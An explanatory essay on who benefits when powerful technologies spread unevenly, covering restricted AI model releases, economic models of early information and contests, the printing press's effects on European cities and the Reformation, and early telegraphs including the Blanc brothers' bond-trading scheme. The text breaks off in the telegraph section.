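# Who gains when a powerful technology is adopted unevenly: from the printing press to AI agents

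## What it means to adopt a powerful technology first

Some technologies let their users do far more than rivals who lack them. A workshop with a printing press could produce books faster than a room of scribes, and a merchant near a telegraph office could learn a distant price before one who waited for the mail. Such tools usually reach some people weeks or decades before others. The question is whether those who get them first keep what they gain. The printing press, the telegraph, algorithmic trading (the use of computer programs to buy and sell on financial markets) and cryptocurrency have been around long enough to suggest an answer, while AI agents, the fifth case, are still being adopted.

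Project Glasswing is a recent and fairly small example of early adoption. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic (2026) announced that Apple, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and others would use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to secure important software. The project began with roughly 50 partners and opened to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later a version of the model went on general sale. A bank that joined at the start therefore had about nine weeks with a tool that a bank outside the project could not buy. It keeps the benefit of every security hole it closed in that time. It is less clear whether it keeps an edge over the other bank, which can now buy a weakened version of the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the public version passes queries on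 some topics to a less capable model.

### The terms

A capability-amplifying technology is a tool that lets its users do, learn or decide much more than people without it. If everyone has the tool, it may make them all richer, but it gives no one an advantage over others. An early adopter is a person, firm, city or state that uses the technology while most of its rivals do not. Diffusion is the spread of the technology from its first users to the rest of a population.

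Two measures describe how far ahead an early adopter is. The adoption gap is the difference in use between two groups at a given moment. It can be a difference in access, quality or quantity, so the gap between two firms can be large even when both have the technology. Lead time is how long an early adopter has a capability before its rivals have the equivalent.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Restricted release means giving only chosen users access to a model, temporarily or permanently. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models,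 which also come with their training data and code.

Lead time is fairly easy to measure for a restricted release. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a widely used index of AI models on 28 October 2026, only selected users could run it (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026), which gave the selected users a lead of 13 days. The partners who started with Mythos Preview had a lead of 63 days. Some restrictions have no end date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model released to all users, along with a version of the same underlying model that has fewer safeguards and is for organisations that apply and pass a check.

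The gap between closed and open-weight models is harder to measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the score of each major open-weight model and finds the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. By this method, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and it had grown by a day every day since, so the result depends partly on the date of measurement. It also depends on the task: *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Public scores also leave out any extra lead held by the developers of closed models, who, Raschka notes, may have reached the same levels earlier with private models.

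### Four roles

The gains from a powerful technology may go to any of four parties. Their prospects are quite different, but talk of "whoever got there first" tends to conflate them. The inventor makes the technology, the early adopter uses it before rivals do, the infrastructure owner controls something users need to run it, and the late adopter takes it up when most others already have it.

Inventors often profit less from a technology than others do. The economist David Teece uses the CAT scanner as a classic example. The British firm EMI developed it, but *Appropriability strategies to capture value from innovation* lists EMI among the innovators that lost out to imitators or fast followers, in this case GE Medical Systems. According to *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, the main winners are often followers, customers and suppliers, and the inventor often loses for lack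 of complementary capacity such as manufacturing. Users also need complements, the things that a technology requires to produce value, such as skills, capital, data or organisation. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) points out that people with equal formal access to AI agents can get very different results, because the skills and knowledge that turn an agent's output into something valuable are unevenly spread.

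In theory, infrastructure owners have the most comfortable position. They may control a chokepoint, a part of a network that one party controls and others must use, which lets them charge early and late adopters alike. For AI agents, Sharp and colleagues name cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions as the likely gatekeepers, since an agent that cannot connect to other systems can only give advice. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, sees the same pattern in personal computing, the internet and mobile phones, in which use spreads quickly while production stays in few hands. This is more a broad historical analogy than a measurement, but if it holds, the adoption gap among users can close while infrastructure owners keep getting richer.

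Late adopters also have an advantage because they skip the expensive early version. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens (a token is a small chunk of text) for Fable 5 in June 2026 and $8 for Fable 5.2 in November. A firm that waited those five months paid a fifth less per input token for a better model. Whether the wait was wise depends on what its rivals did in the meantime.

One party can fill several roles. A frontier AI developer invents its models, owns the service that gives customers access to them, and can use them in its own work before anyone else.

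### Three kinds of gain

An early adopter can use its lead to produce more, to take from slower rivals, or to change the rules while it is ahead.

In the simple case, a firm with a better tool makes more goods, or the same goods at lower cost. While its rivals lack the tool, it earns a rent, meaning income above what competition would allow. As the tool spreads, the rent normally disappears and customers get the lower prices. Nobody has to lose for the firm to gain, although competitors who cannot keep up often do.

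Changing the rules means turning a temporary lead into something that outlasts it: a law, a technical standard, an exclusive contract. It need not involve any plan to exclude. If public offices redesign their procedures around people who have AI agents, Sharp and colleagues warn, citizens without one could be worse off than before. (Why some leads become permanent in this way is a question with several competing answers.)

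Taking from slower rivals is harder to spot because it can look just like producing more. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's classic paper *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) distinguishes discovery, which is finding out something nature would never reveal on its own, from foreknowledge, which is learning early what everyone will eventually know, such as next year's weather.

The argument uses an imaginary economy with one good, corn. Everyone has 100 units now, plus claims to 200 units next year if the weather is good and 80 units if it is bad. The probability of good weather is 60 per cent. People can trade these claims in advance, and a claim to one unit costs 0.3 units of present corn for good weather and 0.5 for bad weather. Now one person learns for certain that the weather will be good. Nobody else knows that the bad-weather claims are worthless, so this person sells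 their 80 for 40 units of present corn and uses that corn to buy 133 good-weather claims. Next year they have 333 units instead of 200. The economy has produced no extra corn, so the whole gain came from the people on the other side of the trades.

Suppose instead that everyone hears the forecast at the same time. The price of good-weather claims rises to 0.5, the price of bad-weather claims falls to zero, and each person ends up with the same 200 units they would have had anyway. Hirshleifer concludes that such a community should pay nothing for the forecast, even though any one member would pay a lot to be the only one who has it.

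The result weakens once people can plant as well as trade. A public forecast then benefits society because everyone plants for the right weather, but a private forecast still may not. The informed person goes on planting for bad weather that will never come, because claims to bad-weather crops still sell for more and they can sell before the truth is out. However, a speculator who has already placed their bets wants the news to spread so that prices move their way, and once it spreads, other people can act on it. The model also assumes perfect markets. Hirshleifer allows that information that helps buyers and sellers find each other may benefit everyone, and real markets have plenty of room for such gains. So the private value of early news can greatly exceed its social value, but by how much depends on the case.

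Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to stop others from copying it. But he also knew before anyone else that the prices of cotton, cotton land, enslaved people and key points in the transport network were likely to change. Hirshleifer thinks it very likely that some people made money on those changes, though apparently Whitney did not. Such gains only transfer wealth, and their size has no fixed relation to how useful the invention is. A minor change in locomotives might send a new railway line along a different route and enrich or ruin the landowners on either one. Speculators may also have little money to bet, and something unrelated may move the price the other way.

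### How much a lead is worth

The value of adopting a tool early depends on how the tool affects its user's output. Suppose a tool raises output by 20 per cent, and A and B are identical except that A gets it three years earlier.

If the 20 per cent is a one-off rise in the level of output, A produces an extra 0.2 of a year's output in each of the three years before B gets the tool, for a total of 0.6. After that, the two produce the same amount again. If instead the tool adds 20 percentage points to annual growth, and B does not grow in the meantime, A's output after three years is 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73 times B's. Once B gets the tool, both grow at the same rate, so A's output stays 1.73 times B's until something else closes the gap.

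When the lead is short, it makes little difference which kind of tool it is. With a lead of 93 days, like the open-weight lag in December 2026, the one-off version is worth about 5 per cent of a year's output, and the growth version leaves A about 5 per cent larger.

That might suggest that short leads are harmless. It depends on what A and B are competing for. Economists describe contests with a formula that turns each side's effort into a chance of winning; Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya mention political campaigns and sports among the uses. The version below comes from Gordon Tullock, and Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discusses it at length:

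p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here p is A's probability of winning, or A's share of a divisible prize. The resources that A and B put into the contest are x and y, and m measures how strongly the outcome depends on the difference between x and y. If x and y are equal, p is one half for any m. As m grows without limit, the side that puts in more becomes certain to win, like the highest bidder in an auction.

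| A's edge over B | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent (x = 1.05y) | 51% | 54% | 62% |
| 20 per cent (x = 1.2y) | 55% | 63% | 86% |
| 73 per cent (x = 1.73y) | 63% | 84% | over 99% |

With a 20 per cent edge, A wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1 and 86 per cent at m = 10. The same edge matters far more where small differences decide the winner. A shop with slightly better software than a nearby competitor probably gets slightly more customers, while a bidder with a similar advantage may get every contract.

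The formula depends on m, which nobody observes directly, so an analyst has to estimate it or guess. And because only the ratio of x to y counts, a side that puts in nothing loses everything, however little the other side puts in. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio form suits contests on open ground with full information. Where the weaker side has places to hide, or the winner gets tired or distracted, a formula based on the difference between x and y seems to fit better, and under that formula the loser keeps something. In one of the paper's examples, a player who values the prize a quarter as much as the opponent does gives up completely and still gets 6.7 per cent of it. Conceding may therefore sometimes be sensible for a late adopter.

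### Four questions for every case

Any account of who gained has to name a role, such as inventor, user or infrastructure owner, because "the printers" or "the AI companies" may fill all three at once.

If total output rose, the early adopter's gain may have come at nobody's expense. But if it came from trading on early news, as in the corn economy, someone on the other side of the trade lost money and may never have found out.

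An early adopter's lead lasts until rivals have the equivalent in use, which can be well after they could first have bought it. Measuring how long the adopter benefited also means checking whether its gains lasted after rivals caught up.

An early adopter's lead may have ended because rivals copied the tool or bought it more cheaply, a government stepped in, or a newer technology made the old one obsolete. In some cases the lead has not ended yet.

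## The printing press, 1450 to 1600

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in the German city of Mainz around 1450. The Chinese had already been printing whole pages from carved woodblocks since at least the ninth century, as Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023) points out, and printers in China and Korea later used movable type made of wood, ceramic and metal. But most European book-makers still copied by hand, and some cities got the new method decades before others. Surviving records show which cities those were and how large they became, so we can check whether they did better.

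### What a press saved

A scribe had to write out every copy of a book, while a printer set the type once and could then print as many copies as people would buy. *New media and competition* (2019), a study of European printing from 1454 to 1600 by the economists Dittmar and Seabold, includes the example of a 1483 edition of Plato's dialogues. It puts the cost of typesetting that edition at 3 florins for every 20 pages. A good scribe would copy 20 pages for 1 florin. Counting only typesetting, the printer matched the scribe's cost by the third copy, and the print run was almost 1,000 copies.

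*Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) reports that real book prices fell by two thirds between 1450 and 1500, partly because paper-making and ink improved alongside the press. Most of the saving came early. Printing technology then barely changed for three centuries, and Dutch book prices took until 1800 to halve again. By 1500 European presses had printed nearly eight million books. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) suggests this may be more than scribes had produced in the previous thousand years.

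### Why it spread slowly

The hard part of printing was making the type. A printer needed large numbers of metal letters, made from an alloy that was strong enough to print with and kept its shape as it cooled. A precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony met both needs, and the few men who knew it tried to keep it secret. When one of Gutenberg's first business partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to the dead man's house to take a press apart before the heirs could get it. The first known published blueprint for making type appeared only in 1540, in Vannoccio Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia*.

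Knowledge of printing spread when trained printers moved. Almost all the printers who set up across Europe before 1500 were Germans, and most had trained with Gutenberg and his partners or with their former apprentices. Gutenberg's circle had the trade to itself for about a decade. Bamberg had a workshop by 1459, according to History of the Germans' *How Printing Changed the World*, and others followed in Cologne in 1465, Venice in 1469 and Paris in 1470. By the end of the century printers had set up in 205 cities, but 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press.

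Printers also needed capital and skilled labour, the press's main complements. Someone who could not make type had to buy equipment that cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, then pay for paper and wait for the books to sell. Many early printers moved from town to town looking for a backer. Some towns had more mechanical skill than others. *A time to print, a time to reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2019) finds that towns with mechanical clocks were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, presumably because they already had people with the mechanical skills that printing required.

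Cities without a press could import books, but transport was expensive, so the uneven spread of presses affected anyone who wanted to read. Books were heavy, and damp ruined them. Carriage and insurance for 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost the equivalent of 30 days' wages for a skilled craftsman. The Swiss schoolmaster Thomas Platter recalled in his autobiography a school in the early 1500s where none of the pupils had a printed book and the teachers had to dictate each text before they could explain it.

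### Did printing cities grow faster?

Dittmar's 2011 article is the main attempt to measure how the press affected the cities that adopted it early. Wage records survive for too few cities to be useful, so Dittmar compares populations. Early modern cities had more deaths than births and grew by attracting migrants, so their size is a rough sign of how well their economies were doing.

The simplest method compares cities that got a press between 1450 and 1500 with cities that did not, allowing for population, universities, access to water, political institutions and other factors. The two groups grew at about the same rate from 1400 to 1500. In the next century the printing cities grew by 0.19 log points more, which made them about 21 per cent larger than they would otherwise have been. A second method, which follows the same 202 cities over several centuries, gives a larger effect.

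Printers may have chosen cities that were about to boom anyway, so Dittmar uses distance from Mainz as an instrument, which is something that makes some cities more likely to get the technology for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Travelling printers carried the secret of type out of Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press than similar cities further away. If being near Mainz had no other effect on growth after 1500, any extra growth near Mainz must have come from printing.

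Being about 2.7 times as far from Mainz (one unit on the logarithmic scale of distance) cut a city's chance of having a press by about 0.06 and its growth by about 0.03 log points. Dividing the loss in growth by the drop in the chance of a press puts the effect of having a press at around 0.5 log points, or 0.58 with unrounded numbers.

A city without a press that had 10,000 people in 1500 and grew at about the average rate would have had 13,000 in 1600. The table shows the 1600 population each estimate implies for the same city if it had adopted printing early.

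| Method | Printing effect (log points) | Population in 1600 with a press |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of similar cities | 0.19 | 15,700 |
| Same cities over time | 0.34 | 18,300 |
| Same cities over time, ports only | 1.39 | 52,200 |
| Same cities over time, non-ports only | 0.10 | 14,400 |
| Distance from Mainz | 0.58 | 23,200 |

Dittmar estimates that cities with printing presses grew 60 per cent faster than similar cities between 1500 and 1600, but the range around that estimate is wide. Even his higher estimate, based on distance from Mainz, is only about 0.6 per cent of extra growth a year, which would have been hard to notice at the time.

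Ports account for most of the effect. Dittmar suggests this is because printers sold knowledge that was useful in long-distance trade, and ports had the most of that trade. Printers do not seem to have sought ports out, since ports were slightly less likely than other cities to get a press. But only 16 ports in this sample adopted early, so the estimate that a press quadrupled a port's population is too uncertain to take literally.

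Printing cities gained their lead mostly in the sixteenth century. They show no statistically clear growth advantage in either of the next two centuries, although the comparison of similar cities suggests that they kept their earlier gains. Without adjustments, their lead in growth shrinks from 20 points in 1600 to 7 points by 1800. In Germany, where the press originated, printing cities grew more slowly than other cities over the three centuries, largely because of the Thirty Years' War.

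### Objections to the growth estimates

Other economic historians have found very little effect of printing on whole economies. Gregory Clark finds no growth in aggregate productivity associated with the spread of the press. Joel Mokyr also thinks the aggregate effect was small, though he counts the press among the most important inventions for making existing knowledge easier to access. Books were a tiny part of the economy, so even a huge fall in their price could not directly raise total output much. Dittmar replies that this leaves out what people did with the books, which should be the source of the benefits.

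Both sides could be right, because a merchant who moved to a printing city made that city bigger and another place smaller. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 per cent of European city growth in the sixteenth century, assuming that presses in some cities did not slow growth in others. He gives evidence for that assumption, but if it is even partly wrong, some of the early adopters' gain was a transfer from other cities, like the profit of the well-informed trader in Hirshleifer's corn economy.

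The use of distance from Mainz as an instrument is also disputed. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, argues that this distance should hardly have mattered by 1500, because more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries already had presses by 1480 and most places had a printer somewhere in the region. Zhao also objects that many things vary smoothly across a map, so distance from almost any point will be correlated with them. In Zhao's simulations, the outcome depended entirely on distance from one random point, yet distance from a second, irrelevant point appeared to matter in 94 per cent of trials.

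Dittmar had partly anticipated this. The 2011 article repeats the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and only distance from Mainz has a statistically significant effect. Distance from Mainz also had no clear relationship with growth before printing. The early printers did come from Mainz, which is the kind of historical evidence Zhao asks for. But five alternative cities is not many. When Zhao tried 25 alternative places in someone else's study of how Protestantism spread from Wittenberg, 24 gave significant results, including Rome.

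The lower estimates seem safer because they do not rely on the instrument. They could still be biased, because the skilled people who kept the town clock running might have both attracted printers and made the town richer. But in that case we would expect these towns to have already been growing faster before 1500, and they were not.

### Who made money

Gutenberg did badly out of his invention. He had borrowed heavily from Johann Fust, a Mainz financier, who sued him and won in 1455, when the Bible was finished or nearly finished. Historians generally think that Gutenberg had to hand over his equipment. Yet Quillette reports that buyers had taken every copy of the Bible by March of that year. Fust carried on the business with Peter Schöffer, who had worked for Gutenberg, while Gutenberg ended his life on a pension from the archbishop. Like EMI with the CAT scanner, Gutenberg had the idea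 but lacked a complement, in his case capital.

Capital remained important. The contracts that set up the largest Venetian printing syndicates in the early 1500s required sums worth more than 1,000 years of an unskilled worker's wages. Nearly 40 per cent of the cities with printing had only one firm, and firms in the other cities often agreed not to compete. Such firms could earn profits above the competitive level long after the technology had stopped being new. Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019) uses Dittmar and Seabold's data to report that book prices in a city fell by 25 per cent within a decade when one more printer opened there, which gives an idea of the size of these profits.

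Many printers failed, including some of the earliest. Conrad Sweynheym and Arnold Pannartz brought printing to Italy in the 1460s. They had a lead over nearly every other printer in the country, but they printed more classical texts than the market wanted. By 1472 their house was full of unsold sheets, and they were asking the pope for help.

Scribes lost business slowly, and hand copying continued for well over a century. Summarizing the research, Dittmar notes that scribes, princes and the Church did not resist the press. Some scribes changed trades. Schöffer had copied manuscripts in Paris before he became one of the most successful printers of his day.

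Merchants probably gained the most among ordinary users. The *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, the first known printed mathematics book, was for young men who wanted to go into trade. It was one of many manuals that taught readers to work out interest, exchange rates and each partner's share of a profit. In 1494 Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping. Italian merchants had used these methods since the 1300s, but the methods had not spread far. Some manuals had tables for interest and tariffs, so that a merchant could look up the answer.

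Dittmar and Seabold find that cities that printed more of these manuals grew more between 1500 and 1600, and that no other kind of printing is reliably linked to growth. But booming cities may have wanted more manuals, so Dittmar and Seabold use printers' deaths to separate the effect of the manuals from the effect of growth. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth*, which covers more than 7,000 firms, finds that a firm's output fell sharply when its owner died, but new firms entered and the city's market became more competitive for years afterwards. A printer's death has little to do with whether a city is about to prosper, so it works as an instrument that does not rely on geography.

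The deaths of printers who produced manuals led to more manuals and faster city growth, while the deaths of other printers had almost no effect on either. In German cities, people who were young adults when the supply of manuals rose were also more likely to appear in a national biographical dictionary for achievements in business or the professions, but not for careers in the Church or as nobles. This is better evidence that printing raised output than the presence of a press alone, because it shows what people learned and who used it.

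### Luther and the printers

The Catholic Church adopted printing about sixty years before its opponents did, and mostly used it to do what it was already doing more cheaply. It ordered printed prayer books, ordinances, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, the certificates that promised to reduce the punishment for sins. Monasteries also invited printers in.

Martin Luther, a professor in the small town of Wittenberg, attacked the sale of indulgences in his Ninety-five Theses of October 1517. Before the end of the year, printers as far away as Basel had published his writings. By 1520 he had written 30 publications, which had sold more than 300,000 copies. Most books printed before 1500 were in Latin, but 86.5 per cent of the Luther pamphlets in Zhao's sample of surviving editions from 1517 to 1530 were in German. A typical pamphlet had about eight pages, so it was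 cheap and easy to hide. In many towns perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of people could read, and 30 per cent at most, but literate people read aloud to the rest in inns, workshops and markets.

Rubin tested whether the press changed a city's religion, using data on which cities in central and western Europe had a press by 1500 and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. Rubin controlled for population, universities, bishops, political independence and distance from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zürich, and used distance from Mainz as the instrument for printing. In the 2012 version, a city with a press was 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530. The effect fell to 43.6 points by 1560 and 28.7 by 1600. *Printing and Protestants*, the version published in 2014, reports an effect of at least 29 points for 1600.

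These effects are very large and depend heavily on the instrument. In the raw data, cities with presses were less likely to become Protestant, because Italy and Spain had many presses and stayed Catholic. Once Rubin controls for population and for whether a city answered directly to the emperor, the relationship turns positive but is not statistically significant. Zhao's objection therefore matters more here than for city growth, where the simple comparisons already show an effect.

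However, some of Zhao's own evidence supports Rubin's account of how print worked. Almost half of the Luther pamphlets in the sample came from presses more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg, and titles reached distant cities about a month later, on average, than nearby ones. This is evidence against the view that Protestant ideas spread gradually outwards from Wittenberg. But the pamphlets could appear so quickly in so many places because local printers could reprint them.

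The number of printers in a city also seems to have mattered. A lone printer on good terms with the authorities had reasons to refuse a dangerous pamphlet, but a printer with competitors could expect one of them to take it. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a reprint of an early account of Dittmar and Seabold's work, describes a test on more than 190 German-speaking towns, of which 55 had printing before 1517. Towns with more printing firms before Luther later produced more Protestant works, even after accounting for their earlier output.

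Dittmar and Seabold get the same result when they use the deaths of printers just before 1517 as the source of extra competition. Cities with more Protestant printing were also more likely to pass Reformation laws, which often set up public schools and other services. This suggests that access to a press mattered less than whether anyone could control what was printed.

### Who got the Church's wealth

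Cities and territories that turned Protestant usually stripped the old clergy of their privileges and took the Church's property. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2018) traced where this wealth went in Germany. Secular rulers closed many monasteries, especially in Protestant areas, and used the resources for their own governments. Graduates of Protestant universities increasingly went into secular jobs. Builders put up fewer churches and more administrative buildings. This was an odd result for the movement, since Luther had wanted religion to play a larger part in people's lives.

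The princes who gained from this had courts and soldiers, so they could take property once the pamphlets had weakened the Church's claim to it. They had not invented the press and were not its first important users. They also decided when to act. *Adopting a New Religion* (Cantoni, 2011) describes introducing Protestantism as a gamble for a territorial lord, because its legal status was unclear and the emperor was Catholic. The gamble became safer once powerful neighbours had gone first. If that is right, a cautious prince might have waited for years even if the press had made a change of religion popular.

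### Revolt and war

In 1524 peasants and some townspeople rose up across much of Germany. Rebels in Memmingen drew up the Twelve Articles, a list of demands that included an end to serfdom and the right of each community to choose its own pastor. Printers reissued the list about 25 times within a few months. The princes crushed the revolt, and by the usual estimate as many as 100,000 people died. Luther, who had at first urged both sides to settle, published a pamphlet telling the princes to kill the rebels. The peasants had used printing early and well, but it did not help them once they had to fight trained soldiers.

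The press is hard to blame for the revolt itself, since French peasants had rebelled in 1358 and English peasants in 1381 without it. Printing probably helped scattered groups make the same demands in the same words, which may have made the revolt larger, but no study of the Peasants' War is comparable to Rubin's work on religion.

The link between printing and the later religious wars is stronger, because printed propaganda had helped to divide Europe. Dittmar therefore does not treat the wars' damage to printing cities as bad luck. Leiden, later famous for its publishers, lost a third of its people when Spanish troops besieged it in the 1570s. During the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, parts of north-eastern Germany lost up to 30 per cent of their population, and the output of German presses fell by roughly 80 per cent. Some cities that had gained from printing suffered for it a century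 later.

It is unclear how much of this would have happened without Gutenberg. The historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin thought printing was enormously important, but they still called it a "ridiculous thesis" that the Reformation was its child. Luther called printing God's greatest gift, but he also credited the Reformation to God's word: "I did nothing. The Word did everything" (quoted in Purvis, *Inky Reformation*).

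Rubin's best argument is that before the printing press, the Church managed to contain critics with complaints similar to Luther's, such as John Wycliffe and Jan Hus. Yet Hus's followers, without presses, held Bohemia against several crusades in the 1420s and 1430s and won a settlement. Luther also had advantages unrelated to print. His prince protected him, and the emperor, Charles V, had to make concessions to the reformers because the Ottomans were threatening central Europe.

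The press probably explains much of the speed and reach of the Reformation in its first fifteen years. It explains less about which places were still Protestant in 1600. By then, Rubin's estimated effect had fallen by almost half, and rulers and armies had decided the religion of many places.

### How governments responded

Governments mostly left early printers alone. The trade was too new to fall under existing guild rules, and Dittmar finds few legal barriers to entry before 1500. An early draft of *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2011) mentions heavier regulation in some places, especially France and England.

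The first interventions often favoured individual printers. In 1469 Venice gave Johannes of Speyer, the city's first printer, the exclusive right to print there for five years, which would have given him control of the whole local trade. But he died within months, the city let the privilege lapse, and many competitors entered the market. Venice became Europe's leading printing centre. Later privileges usually covered a single book for a few years, which protected a publisher's investment without shutting other printers out of the trade.

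Rulers turned to censorship as they saw what print could do. A church council in 1515 told printers to get approval before they published anything. In 1520 the pope ordered the burning of Luther's books, and in 1521 the imperial assembly at Worms banned them throughout the Holy Roman Empire, the loose federation that covered Germany and several neighbouring lands. Pamphlets continued to appear despite the bans. The Empire had dozens of princes and 65 imperial cities, so a printer who got into trouble in one territory could move to another.

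Control worked better where one ruler could enforce it. In 1557 the English crown gave the Stationers' Company, the London book trade's guild, a near-monopoly on printing. In return the company searched for illegal presses and destroyed them. The arrangement protected established printers from competition and let the crown police the trade without paying for it. In 1559 the pope issued the first Roman Index of Forbidden Books, which some Catholic governments enforced more strictly than others. By then Protestant governments were protecting Protestant printers.

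The Ottoman Empire is the standard example of a state that refused the printing press. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Hebrew in Istanbul within a few decades of their expulsion in 1492, but the first press for Ottoman Turkish opened only in the 1720s, under Ibrahim Müteferrika. The usual explanation is that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Arabic script in the 1480s and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Some historians doubt that these bans existed, since the story rests on later reports by Europeans and nobody has produced the decrees.

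Rubin, Metin Coşgel and Thomas Miceli attribute the delay to Ottoman rulers' reliance on religious scholars to declare their rule legitimate. Cheap books would have weakened those scholars' hold on knowledge. European kings depended less on the Church by 1450, so they had less to lose from printing. Alternatively, the delay may reflect low demand rather than official resistance, since few people could read and there was a large, well-organised trade in manuscripts. It is hard to tell how much the delay harmed the Ottomans, because Ottoman and European cities differed in too many other respects for the kind of comparison Dittmar makes within Europe.

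## The telegraph, 1794 to 1918

The telegraph began in France as a chain of towers. Each tower had a long beam on its roof with a movable arm at either end, and an operator with a telescope copied the position he saw on the previous tower. Claude Chappe opened the first line, from Paris to Lille, in 1794. By the 1840s the network covered almost 5,000 kilometres and had more than 530 stations (Field, 1994, *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855*).

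In the mature system the beam and arms could take 98 positions, of which 92 carried text. The codebook had 92 pages with 92 entries each. One signal gave the page and the next gave the line, so two signals could send any of 8,464 words or phrases. In clear weather a signal took about half a minute to travel from Paris to Lille, but the telegraph could not operate in fog or darkness.

Only the state could use the telegraph. Before his death in 1805, Chappe suggested selling the service to merchants and bankers, sending an approved newspaper to the provinces, and telegraphing the results of the national lottery. The government adopted only the last idea, because it was losing money on the lottery. Its betting offices closed before the draw, but local speculators kept taking bets until the results arrived from Paris.

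### The Blanc brothers

François and Louis Blanc traded government bonds in Bordeaux. Prices there followed those in Paris, but the news took several days to arrive by mail coach, so anyone who heard sooner could trade before the local market moved. Some traders tried pigeons and private messengers, but from 1834 the Blancs used the government's telegraph. Schneier (2018) quotes the writer Tom Standage's account of the scheme in *1834*, and a reader's comment below the piece adds details from a French newspaper's report on the charges in January 1837.

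An accomplice in Paris watched the bond market. When prices moved enough to be worth trading on, he posted a parcel of clothing to Tours, about 200 kilometres along the telegraph line to Bordeaux. The type of clothing (gloves, socks or neckties) showed whether prices had risen or fallen, and the colour showed by how much. A bribed telegraph employee at Tours then put a false signal into the next government message, followed by the signal that meant "ignore the last one". Operators further along copied both, since only the official at the end of the line removed mistakes. Outside Bordeaux, a former operator watched the tower through a telescope, noted the false signal and told the brothers.

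The brothers needed the parcels because officials at Tours decoded and corrected messages from Paris before sending them on, and would have removed a false signal added earlier on the line. Their news therefore travelled no faster than ordinary post as far as Tours, and gained its lead over the coach only on the rest of the route.

Nobody seems to have recorded how much the Blancs made. The French postal museum, the Musée de La Poste, calls the profits considerable but gives no sum. The bribes suggest a rough minimum. Two employees at Tours, whose normal pay was 1.50 francs a day, each got 1,500 francs for joining, 150 francs a month and 20 francs per message. The accomplice sent 121 parcels. If both men took every payment for two years, they cost the brothers about 15,000 francs, or about 27 years of an operator's pay. The brothers presumably expected to earn much more than that. As in Hirshleifer's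 corn economy, the early news produced nothing new, so all of their profit came from other people in the Bordeaux bond market.

In 1836 one of the bribed employees fell ill and told a friend about the scheme, hoping the friend would take his place. The brothers went on trial, but France had no law against what they had done, and the government's messages had all arrived with the correct wording. The Blancs kept their money, and François later ran the casino at Monte Carlo.

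The government responded by giving itself a monopoly. An 1837 law made sending signals without permission, by telegraph or any other means, punishable by a month to a year in prison and a fine of 1,000 to 10,000 francs. Field mentions that the authorities also closed a private line that had carried stock exchange prices from Paris to Rouen. The monopoly stopped others from copying the Blancs, but it also meant that the French public could not send telegrams until 1851.

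### Electric telegraphs and the price of cotton

The electric telegraph worked at night and in fog, and it was much cheaper per message than the optical telegraph. Railways in Britain used it from the late 1830s, and Samuel Morse opened a line between Washington and Baltimore in 1844. It could quickly erase an advantage built on older technology. A Philadelphia broker had set up an optical line to New York in 1840 to carry stock prices and lottery news, and Morse's invention put him out of business in 1845.

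The first lasting submarine cable between two countries opened under the Strait of Dover on 13 November 1851. Until then, prices from Paris had reached London at least a day late. Herger (2024), in *Currency speculation around the opening of the telegraph between London and Paris*, studies weekly interest and exchange rates from 1849 to 1854 and finds that London speculators had not, on average, been guessing badly, since returns in the two cities were already close before the cable opened.

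Early news could still have value. Guesses that are right on average can be wrong on most days, and a trader who had that day's Paris price could profit from errors in either direction. Weekly averages would hardly show those profits.

The delay across the Atlantic was much longer, and the evidence there is better. After almost ten years and five attempts, a working cable connected Britain and North America on 28 July 1866. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, uses New York and Liverpool newspapers to track the price of the same grade of American cotton in both cities on 604 working days, from a year before the cable to a year after.

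| | Before the cable | After the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of the latest news from across the Atlantic | 10.0 days | 1.3 days |
| Average price gap between Liverpool and New York | 2.56 pence per pound | 1.65 pence per pound |
| Average exports from New York to Liverpool | 460 bales a day | 632 bales a day |

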